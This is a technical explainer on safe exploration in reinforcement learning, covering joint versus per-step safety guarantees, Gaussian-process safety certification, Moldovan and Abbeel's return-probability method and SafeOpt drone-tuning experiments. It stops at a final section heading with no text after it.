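# Safe exploration with high-probability guarantees: algorithms that learn without entering unsafe states, and their practical limits

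## What the guarantee promises and why it needs prior knowledge

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without making certain errors even once. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually works out a policy that earns it more reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. To improve, the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. An agent learning a video game may lose a few games this way, but with a real vehicle, one bad trial can destroy the vehicle and end the learning.

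Since the 2010s, researchers have built algorithms with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state while learning, where δ is a small number chosen by the user. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) put the problem on the agenda of AI safety research, though it already had a sizeable literature by then.

Ordinary exploration rules offer no such protection. Some occasionally choose an action at random. Others favour states that the agent has rarely visited, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Under either rule, the agent will eventually try the fatal action because it is among those the agent has not yet tried.

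The theory behind such rules offers guarantees, but nearly all of it assumes that the agent can recover from any error, as Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Some of it assumes a reset, in which someone outside the system returns it to a starting state so that a new trial can begin. Some assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which Moldovan and Abbeel call ergodicity, so that the agent can always leave a bad state on its own. Neither assumption holds for a rover at the bottom of a crater it cannot climb out of.

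A high average reward can hide the risk of permanent failure. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowded area, and on average one trip in 100 ends with somebody wrecking the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so an agent that maximises the average per trip takes the direct route. A robot that always does so completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can keep earning.

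### The terms of the guarantee

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and a rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action alone. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through. If the agent is never reset to a starting state, all its experience lies on a single trajectory, and it has to continue from whatever state a mistake leaves it in.

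Besides the reward, each state s has a safety value g(s), and the state is safe if g(s) is at or above a threshold h. The agent does not know the function g and can only measure it, with some noise, in the states it visits. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars, where g is minus the tangent of the slope and the threshold corresponds to a slope of 29 degrees, so h is about −0.55. Ground with a slope of 20 degrees has the value −0.36 and is safe. The user also gives the agent a safe seed set S₀, a few states that the user knows to be safe before learning starts, and the agent begins in one of them.

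With these terms the guarantee fits on a line:

P( g(sₜ) ≥ h for every step t ) ≥ 1 − δ

Murali and colleagues prove the guarantee in this form. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) had already proved it for every state along any trajectory that its SafeMDP algorithm produces.

Both papers assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so the rover's movements are not random. The randomness is in the sensor, whose noisy readings may mislead the agent about g. The proof groups all such bad luck into one event with probability at most δ. There are no violations, however long the run lasts, unless this event occurs, in which case the theorem does not limit their number or severity. A δ of 0.05 therefore means that a learning run has at most a 5% chance of any violation, not that 5% of the visited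 states are unsafe. This bound is guaranteed only if the theorem's assumptions hold.

### Four promises that sound alike

The formula gives a joint guarantee, which bounds the chance of even one violation in the whole run. Papers on safe learning often give weaker guarantees in similar words, and the difference can be very large.

A per-step guarantee bounds the chance of a violation at each step separately. If each of 525 steps, the number of iterations in the rover experiment of Turchetta and colleagues, had an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99⁵²⁵, or about 99.5%. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. A joint risk of at most 5% can therefore be guaranteed by limiting the risk at each of the 525 steps to 0.0095%, which is roughly a hundred times stricter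 than 1%. This limit works whether or not the steps are independent, and if they are, the exact limit is only slightly higher, at 0.0098%.

Independence is a simplifying assumption. An agent that misjudges one patch of ground will tend to misjudge the patch beside it, so failures cluster. With a per-step bound of 1%, the joint risk could be anywhere between 1% and 100%, and the user cannot narrow that range from the bound alone.

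Both promises can occur in the same paper. Turchetta and colleagues prove a joint guarantee, which covers all iterations together. For their rover experiment, they chose less cautious settings that aim at safety in each iteration, because under the joint version every step beyond the known safe set uses up part of what they call a "probability budget" and the rover explores too cautiously. The rover made no unsafe move in that run, but this is evidence about only one stretch of terrain, and the theorem does not cover the settings used.

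A joint guarantee must also specify the period it covers. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) treats constraints such as a cap on the probability that a robot collides with something during an episode, which is one trial from reset to reset. Such a constraint is joint over the steps of an episode but not over the training run, which may contain thousands of episodes. A policy with a collision probability of exactly 1% per episode, the most a 1% cap allows, will almost certainly have had a collision after 525 independent episodes, by the same arithmetic as before. This may be acceptable for a small drone in a padded room.

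An expected-cost budget limits the average cost of an episode rather than the probability of a violation. The model is then a constrained MDP (CMDP), in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a budget d. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call this one of the most popular formulations. They say it is popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the same tools apply to both.

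But expected cost and the probability of a violation can rank two policies in opposite orders. Let each time step in an unsafe state cost 1, and let the budget be 1 per episode. A robot that brushes against a hazard for one step in every episode has an expected cost of 1 and meets the budget, although it is certain to commit a violation. Another robot stays clear in 95% of episodes and gets stuck in the hazard for 100 steps in the other 5%. Its expected cost is 5, so it exceeds the budget. Mestres and colleagues note that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent, though a suitable choice of cost makes the budget imply the probability bound. Wachi and colleagues show how, again with Boole's inequality. If the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most 0.05, the probability of any unsafe step is at most 0.05 too, so the budget gives joint safety within the episode. Few budgets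 are that tight, and according to the survey, stricter constraints usually reduce reward.

Guarantees also differ in when they start to apply. Many algorithms aim at safety only after training, once the policy has converged. The survey's table of methods lists no safety proof for constrained policy optimization (CPO), a widely used algorithm for expected-cost budgets. Several related algorithms have a proof that applies after convergence, but very few methods for such budgets have one that covers training. Murali and colleagues likewise say that most work on constrained MDPs gives guarantees either after convergence or in expectation. A guarantee that applies only after training may be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator before it is deployed, but it doesn't protect a rover while it learns on Mars.

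Guarantees differ in what they bound and when they take effect, and papers combine these two choices in different ways. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the expected cost to stay within the budget in every episode, starting with the first, and prove that their algorithm achieves this with high probability. This guarantee is as strict as SafeMDP's about timing but much looser about individual violations.

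### Why no first step is safe without assumptions

A guarantee that applies from the first action is difficult to provide because the algorithm must identify catastrophic actions without trying them.

An agent that knows only its seed set cannot tell whether a state s outside it is safe. Its measurements are equally likely in two worlds that agree on every state it has visited but differ in whether s is safe, so it has no basis for acting differently in them. Entering s causes a violation in the world where s is unsafe, while staying away means the agent never learns anything new in the world where s is safe. Measuring the seed states more often does not help, because the agent has no assumption yet that relates a measurement in one state to the value in another.

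Liaw and Plaut give a blunter version of the argument, which they call the "Heaven or Hell problem". One action has unlimited positive reward, the other has unlimited negative reward, and the agent can only guess which is which. There are also impossibility theorems that formalize the argument. Turchetta and colleagues make the same point about the safety function g. If g can jump arbitrarily from one state to the next, the agent cannot ensure that every state it visits is safe.

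The difficulty arises whichever part of the problem is unknown. The rover algorithms take the effects of actions as known and learn g. Vignola and colleagues instead take the cost function as given and learn the dynamics, the function that determines the next state. They call safe exploration "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), safe exploration with a completely unknown model is "almost impossible", because an agent can learn about dangerous transitions only by making them. The paper's remedy is an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. If the set is sure to contain the true next state and every state in it is safe, the action is safe.

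So every algorithm with this kind of guarantee needs some information from outside. Liaw and Plaut survey approaches that give the agent full knowledge of the safety constraint, an action that is always safe to fall back on, or a mentor it can ask. SafeMDP and the algorithms that follow it start from a set of states known to be safe and assume that safety varies smoothly across states.

The seed gives the agent a safe place to start, and it can be very small. Turchetta and colleagues require that the agent can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed, and a single state with an action that leads back to itself satisfies this. The need for a seed has proved hard to remove. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) still starts from a known safe set, and *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) states that safe learning cannot begin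 without one control known to be safe. The latter paper defends this assumption on the grounds that many systems naturally start in safe conditions, as a parked vehicle does, which seems fair for vehicles. It also assumes that the user can reset the system, which is a much stronger assumption.

The seed may also be a policy. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy would stay within the cost budget, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that the prior knowledge allows. A simulator or old data can supply the starting model, as long as the user can bound its error.

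### From one measurement to a safe neighbour

An agent that knows only the seed set of safe states cannot leave it without risking an unsafe state. To expand the set, the agent needs a reason to believe it can infer the safety of neighboring states from its measurements, and the smoothness assumption provides that reason.

The simplest version is a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast g can change per unit of distance d:

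|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

If the agent knows that g(s′) is at least some lower limit l(s′), then g(s) is at least l(s′) − L · d(s, s′). When this bound is at or above h, the agent can certify s as safe without having been there. Suppose the threshold h is 0, the lower limit in the agent's present cell is 1.29, and L is 0.8 per metre. A cell 1 metre away then has a value of at least 0.49, so the agent may enter it. For a cell 2 metres away the bound is −0.31, so the agent cannot enter it yet. If L were set at 1.3, the agent could not certify even the nearest cell and would have to stay where it is. If L is set too small, the bound may be wrong, and the agent could certify a cell that is unsafe.

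Most of the algorithms use a Gaussian process (GP) to compute the lower limit from noisy readings. A GP is a statistical model that estimates the unknown function at each untried point and gives a standard deviation, a measure of how far off the estimate may be. Its main component is the kernel k(s, s′), a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. A common kernel falls off with distance like a bell curve, from near 1 for neighbouring cells to near 0 for distant ones.

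Let y be the list of readings so far, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, k(s) the list of kernel values between s and each measured point, and σ₀² the variance of the noise (I stands for the identity matrix). Before any data the estimate is 0 everywhere. Afterwards the estimate and its variance are

μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + σ₀²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σ₀²I)⁻¹ k(s)

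The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings that gives more weight to closely related points. The variance starts at its prior value k(s, s) and shrinks by an amount that depends on where the agent has measured, not on the values it read.

The agent then puts an interval around the estimate μ(s), extending the same number of standard deviations σ(s) above and below it. This number is the confidence multiplier. In an example with a row of cells 1 metre apart, the prior standard deviation is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The kernel is a bell curve with a length scale of 2 metres, which gives adjacent cells a kernel value of 0.88. The threshold is 0, and the agent has taken one reading, 1.5, in its own cell.

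| Distance from the reading | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower limit, multiplier 2 | Lower limit, multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 1 m | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| 2 m | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | −1.49 |

With a multiplier of 2, the agent can certify the cell at 1 metre but not the one at 2 metres. If it moves to the 1-metre cell and reads 1.4, the lower limit at 2 metres rises from −0.69 to 0.35, and the agent can certify that cell too. The certified safe set, the states that the agent can show to be safe given its data and assumptions, thus grows outwards from the seed. With a multiplier of 3, the first reading does not expand the set. The agent would have to take more readings from where it stands, and these might not be enough, because even an exact value for its own cell leaves some doubt about the next one.

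This is how requiring joint safety makes an algorithm behave timidly. If errors followed a bell curve exactly, cutting the risk at one step about a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.0095%, would mean raising the multiplier only from about 2.3 to 3.7. In the table, an even smaller increase closes the only way out.

A fixed multiplier does not prove safety, however, because nobody can promise that the terrain behaves like a random draw from the GP. The theorems treat g as a fixed unknown function and assume only that it is not too irregular relative to the kernel. They measure irregularity by the norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), roughly the set of all functions built by adding up kernel-shaped bumps. A function that needs tall bumps of opposite sign close together has a large norm. With the kernel of the example, the smoothest function with the value 1 in two adjacent cells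 has a norm of about 1.03, while the smoothest function that drops from 1 in one cell to −1 in the next has a norm of about 4.13. A user who sets the norm bound B to 2 therefore assumes that no such cliff exists. If there is one, the algorithm cannot allow for it until the rover is close to the edge.

Given B, one can choose the multiplier so that, with high probability, all the intervals contain the true values at once. Vignola and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals for their learned dynamics contain the true values at every point, for every component of the state and after every episode. The multiplier grows as B increases, as δ shrinks, and as the information gain γ increases, where γ is the most that can be learned about the function from a given number of measurements under the chosen kernel.

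An algorithm can also work without the GP. Murali and colleagues assume only a known Lipschitz constant, which they consider easier to estimate from data than an RKHS norm, and use a simpler estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings. Their joint guarantee can cover a run of any length because they divide δ among states instead of steps and use, for each state, an inequality that holds at all times simultaneously. They then apply Boole's inequality across the states and the two unknown functions, safety and reward. On their Mars map of 40 by 40 cells, with δ at 0.05, each combination of cell and function gets a failure probability of about 0.0016%.

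The rest follows by induction. Suppose all the intervals are right, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. The seed states are safe by assumption. If every state certified so far is safe, then any new state s was certified from some earlier state s′ with l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. The true value g(s′) is at least l(s′), and g(s) is at least g(s′) − L · d(s, s′), so g(s) is at least h. The agent moves only within the certified set, so it never enters an unsafe state.

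An agent can still get stuck in a state that is above the threshold. A flat ledge, for example, may be safe to stand on but have no safe way off, so an agent that steps onto it can explore no further. Turchetta and colleagues therefore also require that a state be returnable before the agent enters it, meaning that a path through certified states leads from it back to the earlier safe set.

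## Always keeping a way back: Moldovan and Abbeel's method of 2012

The requirement that an agent must be able to get back is older than SafeMDP. It is the only safety requirement in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method. The method has no safety function or threshold, and an agent acts unsafely if it loses the way back.

### Why exploration proofs rely on second chances

R-max, an exploration algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), shows how a typical proof works. The agent plans with a model in which every action it has not yet tried often enough earns the highest possible reward. A plan that is optimal in this model either earns close to the best achievable reward in reality or has a good chance of leading the agent to such an action. Once the agent has tried a state-action pair often enough, it replaces the model's optimistic entry for that pair with the observed frequencies. The model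 has finitely many entries, so the agent has nothing left to learn after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

This count only works if the agent can go back and try again. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which one action is right and every other action leads to a state of very low value. An agent without prior knowledge cannot tell which action is right, and it cannot find out by trying them all if the first wrong one takes it away for good. They conclude that an agent can only learn to act well in states it can visit many times, and that their results are mainly of interest for environments where every state can be reached from every other.

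Theorists now distinguish more strictly between ergodic and communicating MDPs. In *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, Boone (2025) calls an MDP ergodic if the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, and communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other in finite expected time. Moldovan and Abbeel's "ergodic" therefore means "communicating" in Boone's terms. Boone describes this weaker assumption as fairly standard in work on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy.

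Dropping the assumption slows learning even when no action can do damage. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares two nearly identical MDPs. In one, the best policy earns 1 per step, but travel between the most distant states takes 1/ε steps on average, where ε can be arbitrarily small. In the other, some states are unreachable and the best policy earns only 1/2 per step. A learner without prior knowledge can never be sure which MDP it is in, so it has to keep testing. The paper proves that no efficient learner can then achieve logarithmic regret, which is possible when every state is reachable.

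The problem is worse for physical systems, because a mistake can be permanent. People allow for this when they learn. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a model helicopter who at first flies low enough that shutting the helicopter down would land it safely.

### A policy the user can call off

In their method, the agent starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, and updates it with each observation. A rover might, for example, assign a probability of 0.8 to being able to climb a certain slope.

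Suppose the agent leaves its home state s₀ under an exploration policy, and at some time T the user calls it back, perhaps because fuel is running low. The agent then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level q if there is a return policy with which

P( the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall at time T ) ≥ q

This probability is an average over the belief, the random effects of actions and the time of the recall. Moldovan and Abbeel write the level as δ, which can be confusing because their δ is the probability of success, so a level of 0.98 allows a 2% chance of failure. In their model, the recall has the same small probability at every step. In their Mars experiment this probability is 0.001, so the agent explores for about 1,000 steps on average before a recall.

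Moldovan and Abbeel show by counterexample that three simpler definitions of safety do not work. Labeling each state or action as safe or unsafe fails because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but fatal if the agent repeats it forever, so safety depends on the whole policy. Requiring only that a way back exists in each possible world fails because the agent may not know which way that is. If one of two exits leads home and the agent doesn't know which, a way back certainly exists, but an agent that has to commit to one exit gets home only half the time. Using the average of the possible dynamics fails because it can make a dangerous step look perfectly safe, as the three-state example below shows.

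### From a hard problem to a linear program

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether safe policies exist is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. Their proof encodes 3SAT, a standard hard problem, as the problem of getting an agent home. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether a list of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause of a formula has at least one true term among its three. Each clause becomes a stage with three states to choose from, and the agent can only pass through a state whose term is true. It has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution. The same variable can block the way at several stages, so the agent cannot plan each stage separately.

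With known dynamics the problem is easy. The method therefore plans with the average dynamics and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For action a in state s the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, P(s′) is the unknown probability of moving to s′, and p(s′) is its average under the belief. The penalty is zero if the agent knows what the action does and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the return probability computed in this way is never higher than the one in the definition. Any policy that passes the stricter test is therefore safe. Some safe policies fail it, so the agent may explore less than it could.

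At every step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its belief and takes its current state as the new home.
2. It computes the best return policy and, for every state s, a lower limit v(s) on the probability of getting home from s.
3. It looks for the exploration policy with the highest expected reward plus bonus, among those for which the average of v at the time of recall, after penalties, is at least q.
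4. It takes the first action of that policy. If the policy chooses at random between several actions, the agent takes the safest of them.

Step 3 is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the policy uses each action in each state, and both the reward and the safety constraint are linear in them. Step 4 removes the policy's randomness because randomised policies sometimes led to aimless wandering.

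The bonus comes from existing exploration methods. In R-max, it is the maximum reward, given for any transition the agent does not know well enough. The constraint works with any method that uses such a bonus, and the agent stops when no bonus is left to collect.

### An example with three states

An agent in state A can move to B, for a bonus of 1, or drop to C, for a bonus of 3. It can return to A from B. The climb from C back to A either always works or never does, and the agent believes with probability 0.8 that it works.

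Without a safety constraint, the agent drops to C for the larger bonus. A constraint based on the average dynamics would not stop it. In the average model, each attempt to climb succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get out. In reality, a blocked climb stays blocked, so the probability of return is 0.8.

The penalty corrects for this. An attempt to climb has two possible results, and each contributes −0.8 × 0.2, so the penalty is −0.32. An attempt either takes the agent home or leaves it in C with the same options as before, so the lower limit v for C satisfies

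v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v

which gives v = 0.6. The method thus puts the risk of getting stuck at 40%, twice the true 20%.

If the user sets the safety level at 0.98, the agent goes to B. It drops to C only at levels of 0.6 or below (ignoring the small chance of a recall before it moves). At a level of 0.9, the linear program would pick C a quarter of the time, since 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9, and step 4 turns this into a move to B. If the agent can see from B that the climb is clear, its belief that the climb is clear rises to 1, the penalty disappears, and it can visit C.

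One of the paper's grid worlds has the same numbers. A move east has a return probability of 0.8, and Moldovan and Abbeel report that the agent does not move east at level 1.0 but does at levels up to 0.6.

### Results on grids and on a map of Mars

In the grid worlds, every cell has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent initially considers all five equally likely. It can always move down to a neighbouring cell but can climb only one level at a time. On entering a cell, it sees the heights of all neighbouring cells. The bonus for a move is proportional to the number of unseen cells it would reveal. In the paper's examples, an agent with this bonus but no safety constraint gets stuck in pits. The safe agent checks for a way back before it moves, and in one example it reveals the whole map.

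Moldovan and Abbeel also generated random grids of 10 × 10, 20 × 20, 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 cells and ran 1,000, 500, 100 and 20 trials on them, respectively. They compared their safe method with their version of R-max, with the original R-max, and with the near-Bayesian method of Kolter and Ng, which behaves exactly like the original R-max in these worlds. The safety constraint increased the fraction of the grid that the agent explored, since an agent stuck in a pit can't explore any further.

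For the second experiment, they simulated a rover like the Mars Science Laboratory on a real 2 by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 50 × 100 cells, each 20 m across. The rover could move on slopes between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up. The prior belief came from elevation maps by HiRISE, a camera in orbit around Mars, with one measurement per metre and an accuracy of about 25 cm. The rover measured heights from a distance, with less precision for those further away. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table gives the average planning time and the reduction in entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about the heights the rover removed.

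| Setting | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater. At level 0.98 the safe rover learned more than twice as much, and at 0.70 about eleven times as much, though at that level the user accepts a 30% chance of no return. Level 1.0 was impossible, presumably because the belief about each height is a bell curve, which never rules out any height completely. A constraint of 0.98 on the average dynamics did as badly as no constraint, as the three-state example would suggest.

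The results are good evidence that caution helps when mistakes are permanent, but weaker evidence that the guarantee holds. Moldovan and Abbeel report how much the agent explored, but not how often it became unable to return, which is the number to compare with the promised 2%. The Mars results also come from a single area, with one number for each setting.

### Coarse cells, slow planning and a trusted prior

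A 20 m cell is large for a rover. A vertical 1.7 m ledge between the centres of two cells counts as a slope of less than 5 degrees, so the model would allow the rover to drive up it. The prior assigns more uncertainty to rough ground, but it still describes each cell by a single height.

Using 1 m cells would make the linear program much larger, because the same area would have 2 million states instead of 5,000. In an earlier workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel expected that an efficient implementation could handle 10,000 states or more. Turchetta and colleagues consider the method computationally demanding even for small state spaces, because the agent must solve a new program at every step. The delay may not matter for a rover that needs about a quarter of an hour to drive 20 m, but a helicopter could not hover for six seconds before each decision.

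The guarantee also applies to each step separately. Although the run is a single trajectory, every new plan has a new 2% allowance and a new home, and the paper proves no bound for all 15,000 steps together. The actual risk is probably far lower than the sum of the allowances, since many moves cross ground the agent already knows.

The most serious limit is the prior belief. The 98% is an average over the terrains the agent considers possible, weighted by how likely it considers them. If the real terrain is one of the few without a way back, the agent gets stuck, and if the belief gives such terrains too little weight, the agent will get stuck more often than the 98% suggests. In the Mars experiment, the belief treats the heights of different cells as independent, so seeing a steep crater wall does not raise the rover's estimate of the risk in the unseen cell beside it. SafeMDP assumes a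 limit on how irregular the terrain can be instead of a probability for every possible terrain. It checks for a way back with a return operator computed on certified states, which avoids the linear program.

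## Tuning a flying robot's controller without a crash: SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems in which the system returns to its starting state after every trial. The agent therefore does not have to find its own way back, and one trial has no effect on the next. In each trial, SafeOpt tests one setting, such as a pair of numbers that determine how strongly a drone corrects its position, and receives a noisy score. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that Moldovan and Abbeel's problem is more general, but without movement between states the algorithm can be simpler and its guarantees stronger.

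In the original version, a single unknown function f measures both performance and safety. A setting x is safe if f(x) is at least the threshold h, and the algorithm has to find a setting with a high score without testing an unsafe one. The user supplies a finite list of settings, a seed set of safe settings, a kernel with a norm bound B, and a Lipschitz constant L.

### One round of the algorithm

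A round has five steps:

1. The algorithm uses the GP and the confidence multiplier to compute a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for the score of every setting. If an earlier round gave a tighter limit, it keeps that one.
2. It certifies a setting x′ if some setting x that it has already certified satisfies l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. It looks for expanders, which are certified settings whose measurement could allow it to certify more. A setting x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the certified set.
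4. It looks for possible optima, which are certified settings whose upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit in the certified set.
5. Among the expanders and possible optima, it tests the setting with the widest interval and adds the result to its data.

In a small example, the settings are spaced 1 apart on a line, L is 1, and the threshold is 0. The algorithm has certified the first three settings.

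| Setting | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width | Expander? | Possible optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | No | No |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm cannot certify setting 4 yet, because its best bound for that setting is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Setting 1 has the widest interval, but testing it would not help, because it would score less than setting 2 even at its upper limit and is too far from setting 4 to help certify that setting. The algorithm therefore tests setting 3. If the result raises setting 3's lower limit from 0.6 to 1.05, the bound for setting 4 becomes 0.05 and the algorithm can certify setting 4.

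A simpler rule is to test whichever certified setting has the highest upper limit. This rule can get stuck because it may never test a mediocre setting at the edge of the certified set, even when better settings lie beyond that edge. Sui and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid of settings, with 100 safe starting points for each function. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best score that could be reached safely.

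### The safely reachable optimum

No safe algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best setting overall, because the only path to it may pass through unsafe settings. Sui and colleagues therefore compare the setting SafeOpt finds with the best one that a safe algorithm could reach from the seed.

To define this set, suppose the algorithm knows f to within an error of ε at every seed setting. It can then add any setting x for which some x′ in the seed satisfies

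f(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

It repeats this from the enlarged set until it can add nothing more. The safely reachable optimum is the highest value of f in the final set. In the example above, with ε = 0.1, a setting with a true score of 1.2 makes its neighbour reachable, because 1.2 − 0.1 − 1 is above 0. A setting with a true score of 1.05 does not, even if the neighbour is safe.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tests is safe, however many trials it runs, and that after a finite number of trials the setting with the highest lower limit scores within ε of the safely reachable optimum. The safety guarantee depends on the kernel and norm bound being right.

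Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on random functions, on film ratings, and on recorded muscle responses of rats to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. It chose very few settings below the threshold, though it occasionally recommended a film the user had rated too low. None of these tests could damage anything, because the algorithm only looked up or computed the results.

### Thirty flights with a real drone

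*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor tracked by overhead cameras. Its controller had two parameters, called gains, one for how strongly the drone responded to its distance from the target position and one for how strongly it responded to its speed.

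In each flight, the drone had five seconds to move 1 metre to a new position. Larger errors in position, speed and tilt lowered its score, as did using more control effort. A setting counted as safe if it did not score much worse than the starting one. The starting gains, (−0.4, −0.4), kept the drone stable but performed poorly.

The grid had 100 values for each gain, or 10,000 settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash. The same optimisation method without the safety constraint would have started with (0.1, 0.1), where the GP was most uncertain, and made the drone unstable on the first flight.

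SafeOpt ran 30 flights, and none scored below the threshold. The first three used gains close to the starting values. The algorithm next took larger steps to expand the certified set, then smaller ones around the best settings it had found. The final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target. The computation took well under a second per flight on a laptop, so the experiment could run without interruption.

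### How far the experiment was from the theorem

Berkenkamp and colleagues changed two things to make the algorithm practical. They dropped the Lipschitz constant, because it is hard to choose, and certified a setting whenever the GP's lower limit for it was at or above the threshold. To check whether a setting was an expander, they added an imaginary reading equal to its upper limit and counted how many new settings would then be certified. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, later proved that the safety guarantee still holds after this change. They found it difficult to prove that the algorithm still explores everything within safe reach.

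The second change matters more for safety. In the 2015 theorem, the square of the confidence multiplier at trial t is

β = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where γ is the information gain. With a norm bound of 2, an information gain of 20 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier at trial 30 is about 1,250. In the earlier example with the row of cells, this would extend the interval in the agent's own cell by about 125 on each side of an estimate of 1.49, so the algorithm could not leave its seed in any reasonable number of trials.

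The drone experiment used a multiplier of 2. The 2016 paper closes much of the gap with a newer formula:

√β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

For the same numbers, with a noise standard deviation σ of 0.1, this gives a multiplier of about 4. The guarantee about the optimum is still far from practical. Even with the smaller multiplier, the theorem's bound on the number of trials is more than 50 million for 1,000 safely reachable settings and ε = 0.1.

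The 2016 paper notes that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run. With a multiplier of 2 and normally distributed errors, 30 independent flights with settings that barely passed the test would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. The actual risk was lower if many flights used settings that passed by a wide margin, but 30 flights without a violation cannot show how much lower.

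### A crash with a satisfactory score

A guarantee about the score protects the drone only if dangerous settings get low scores. The 2016 paper describes an experiment where this was not the case. The drone used a different controller, again with two parameters, a time constant (lower values mean faster responses) and a damping ratio (which limits overshooting). The starting values were 0.9 and 0.8. The score now depended only on how far the drone was from its target during the five seconds.

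This score rewarded speed. With no other safety constraint, the algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. Such fast responses amplify measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only dangers that the score measures.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a separate constraint, a maximum angular velocity of 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second. In the extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, the GP also models each constraint, and the algorithm tests only settings that meet all of them. The limit was tight, since the drone can hardly make the 1-metre move without reaching 0.4 radians per second. The algorithm stopped expanding the set of settings it considered safe before it violated the limit. The tests showed that more damping allowed a slightly faster response.

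The same method let the drone learn to fly faster. The drone first learned to follow a 1-metre-radius circle at 1 metre per second. The algorithm then treated speed as another input to the GP, so flights at one speed gave information about similar speeds. At each step, it chose the highest speed for which it could certify a setting as safe. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, beyond which it would have strayed too far from the circle.

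### Why SafeOpt cannot cross a gap

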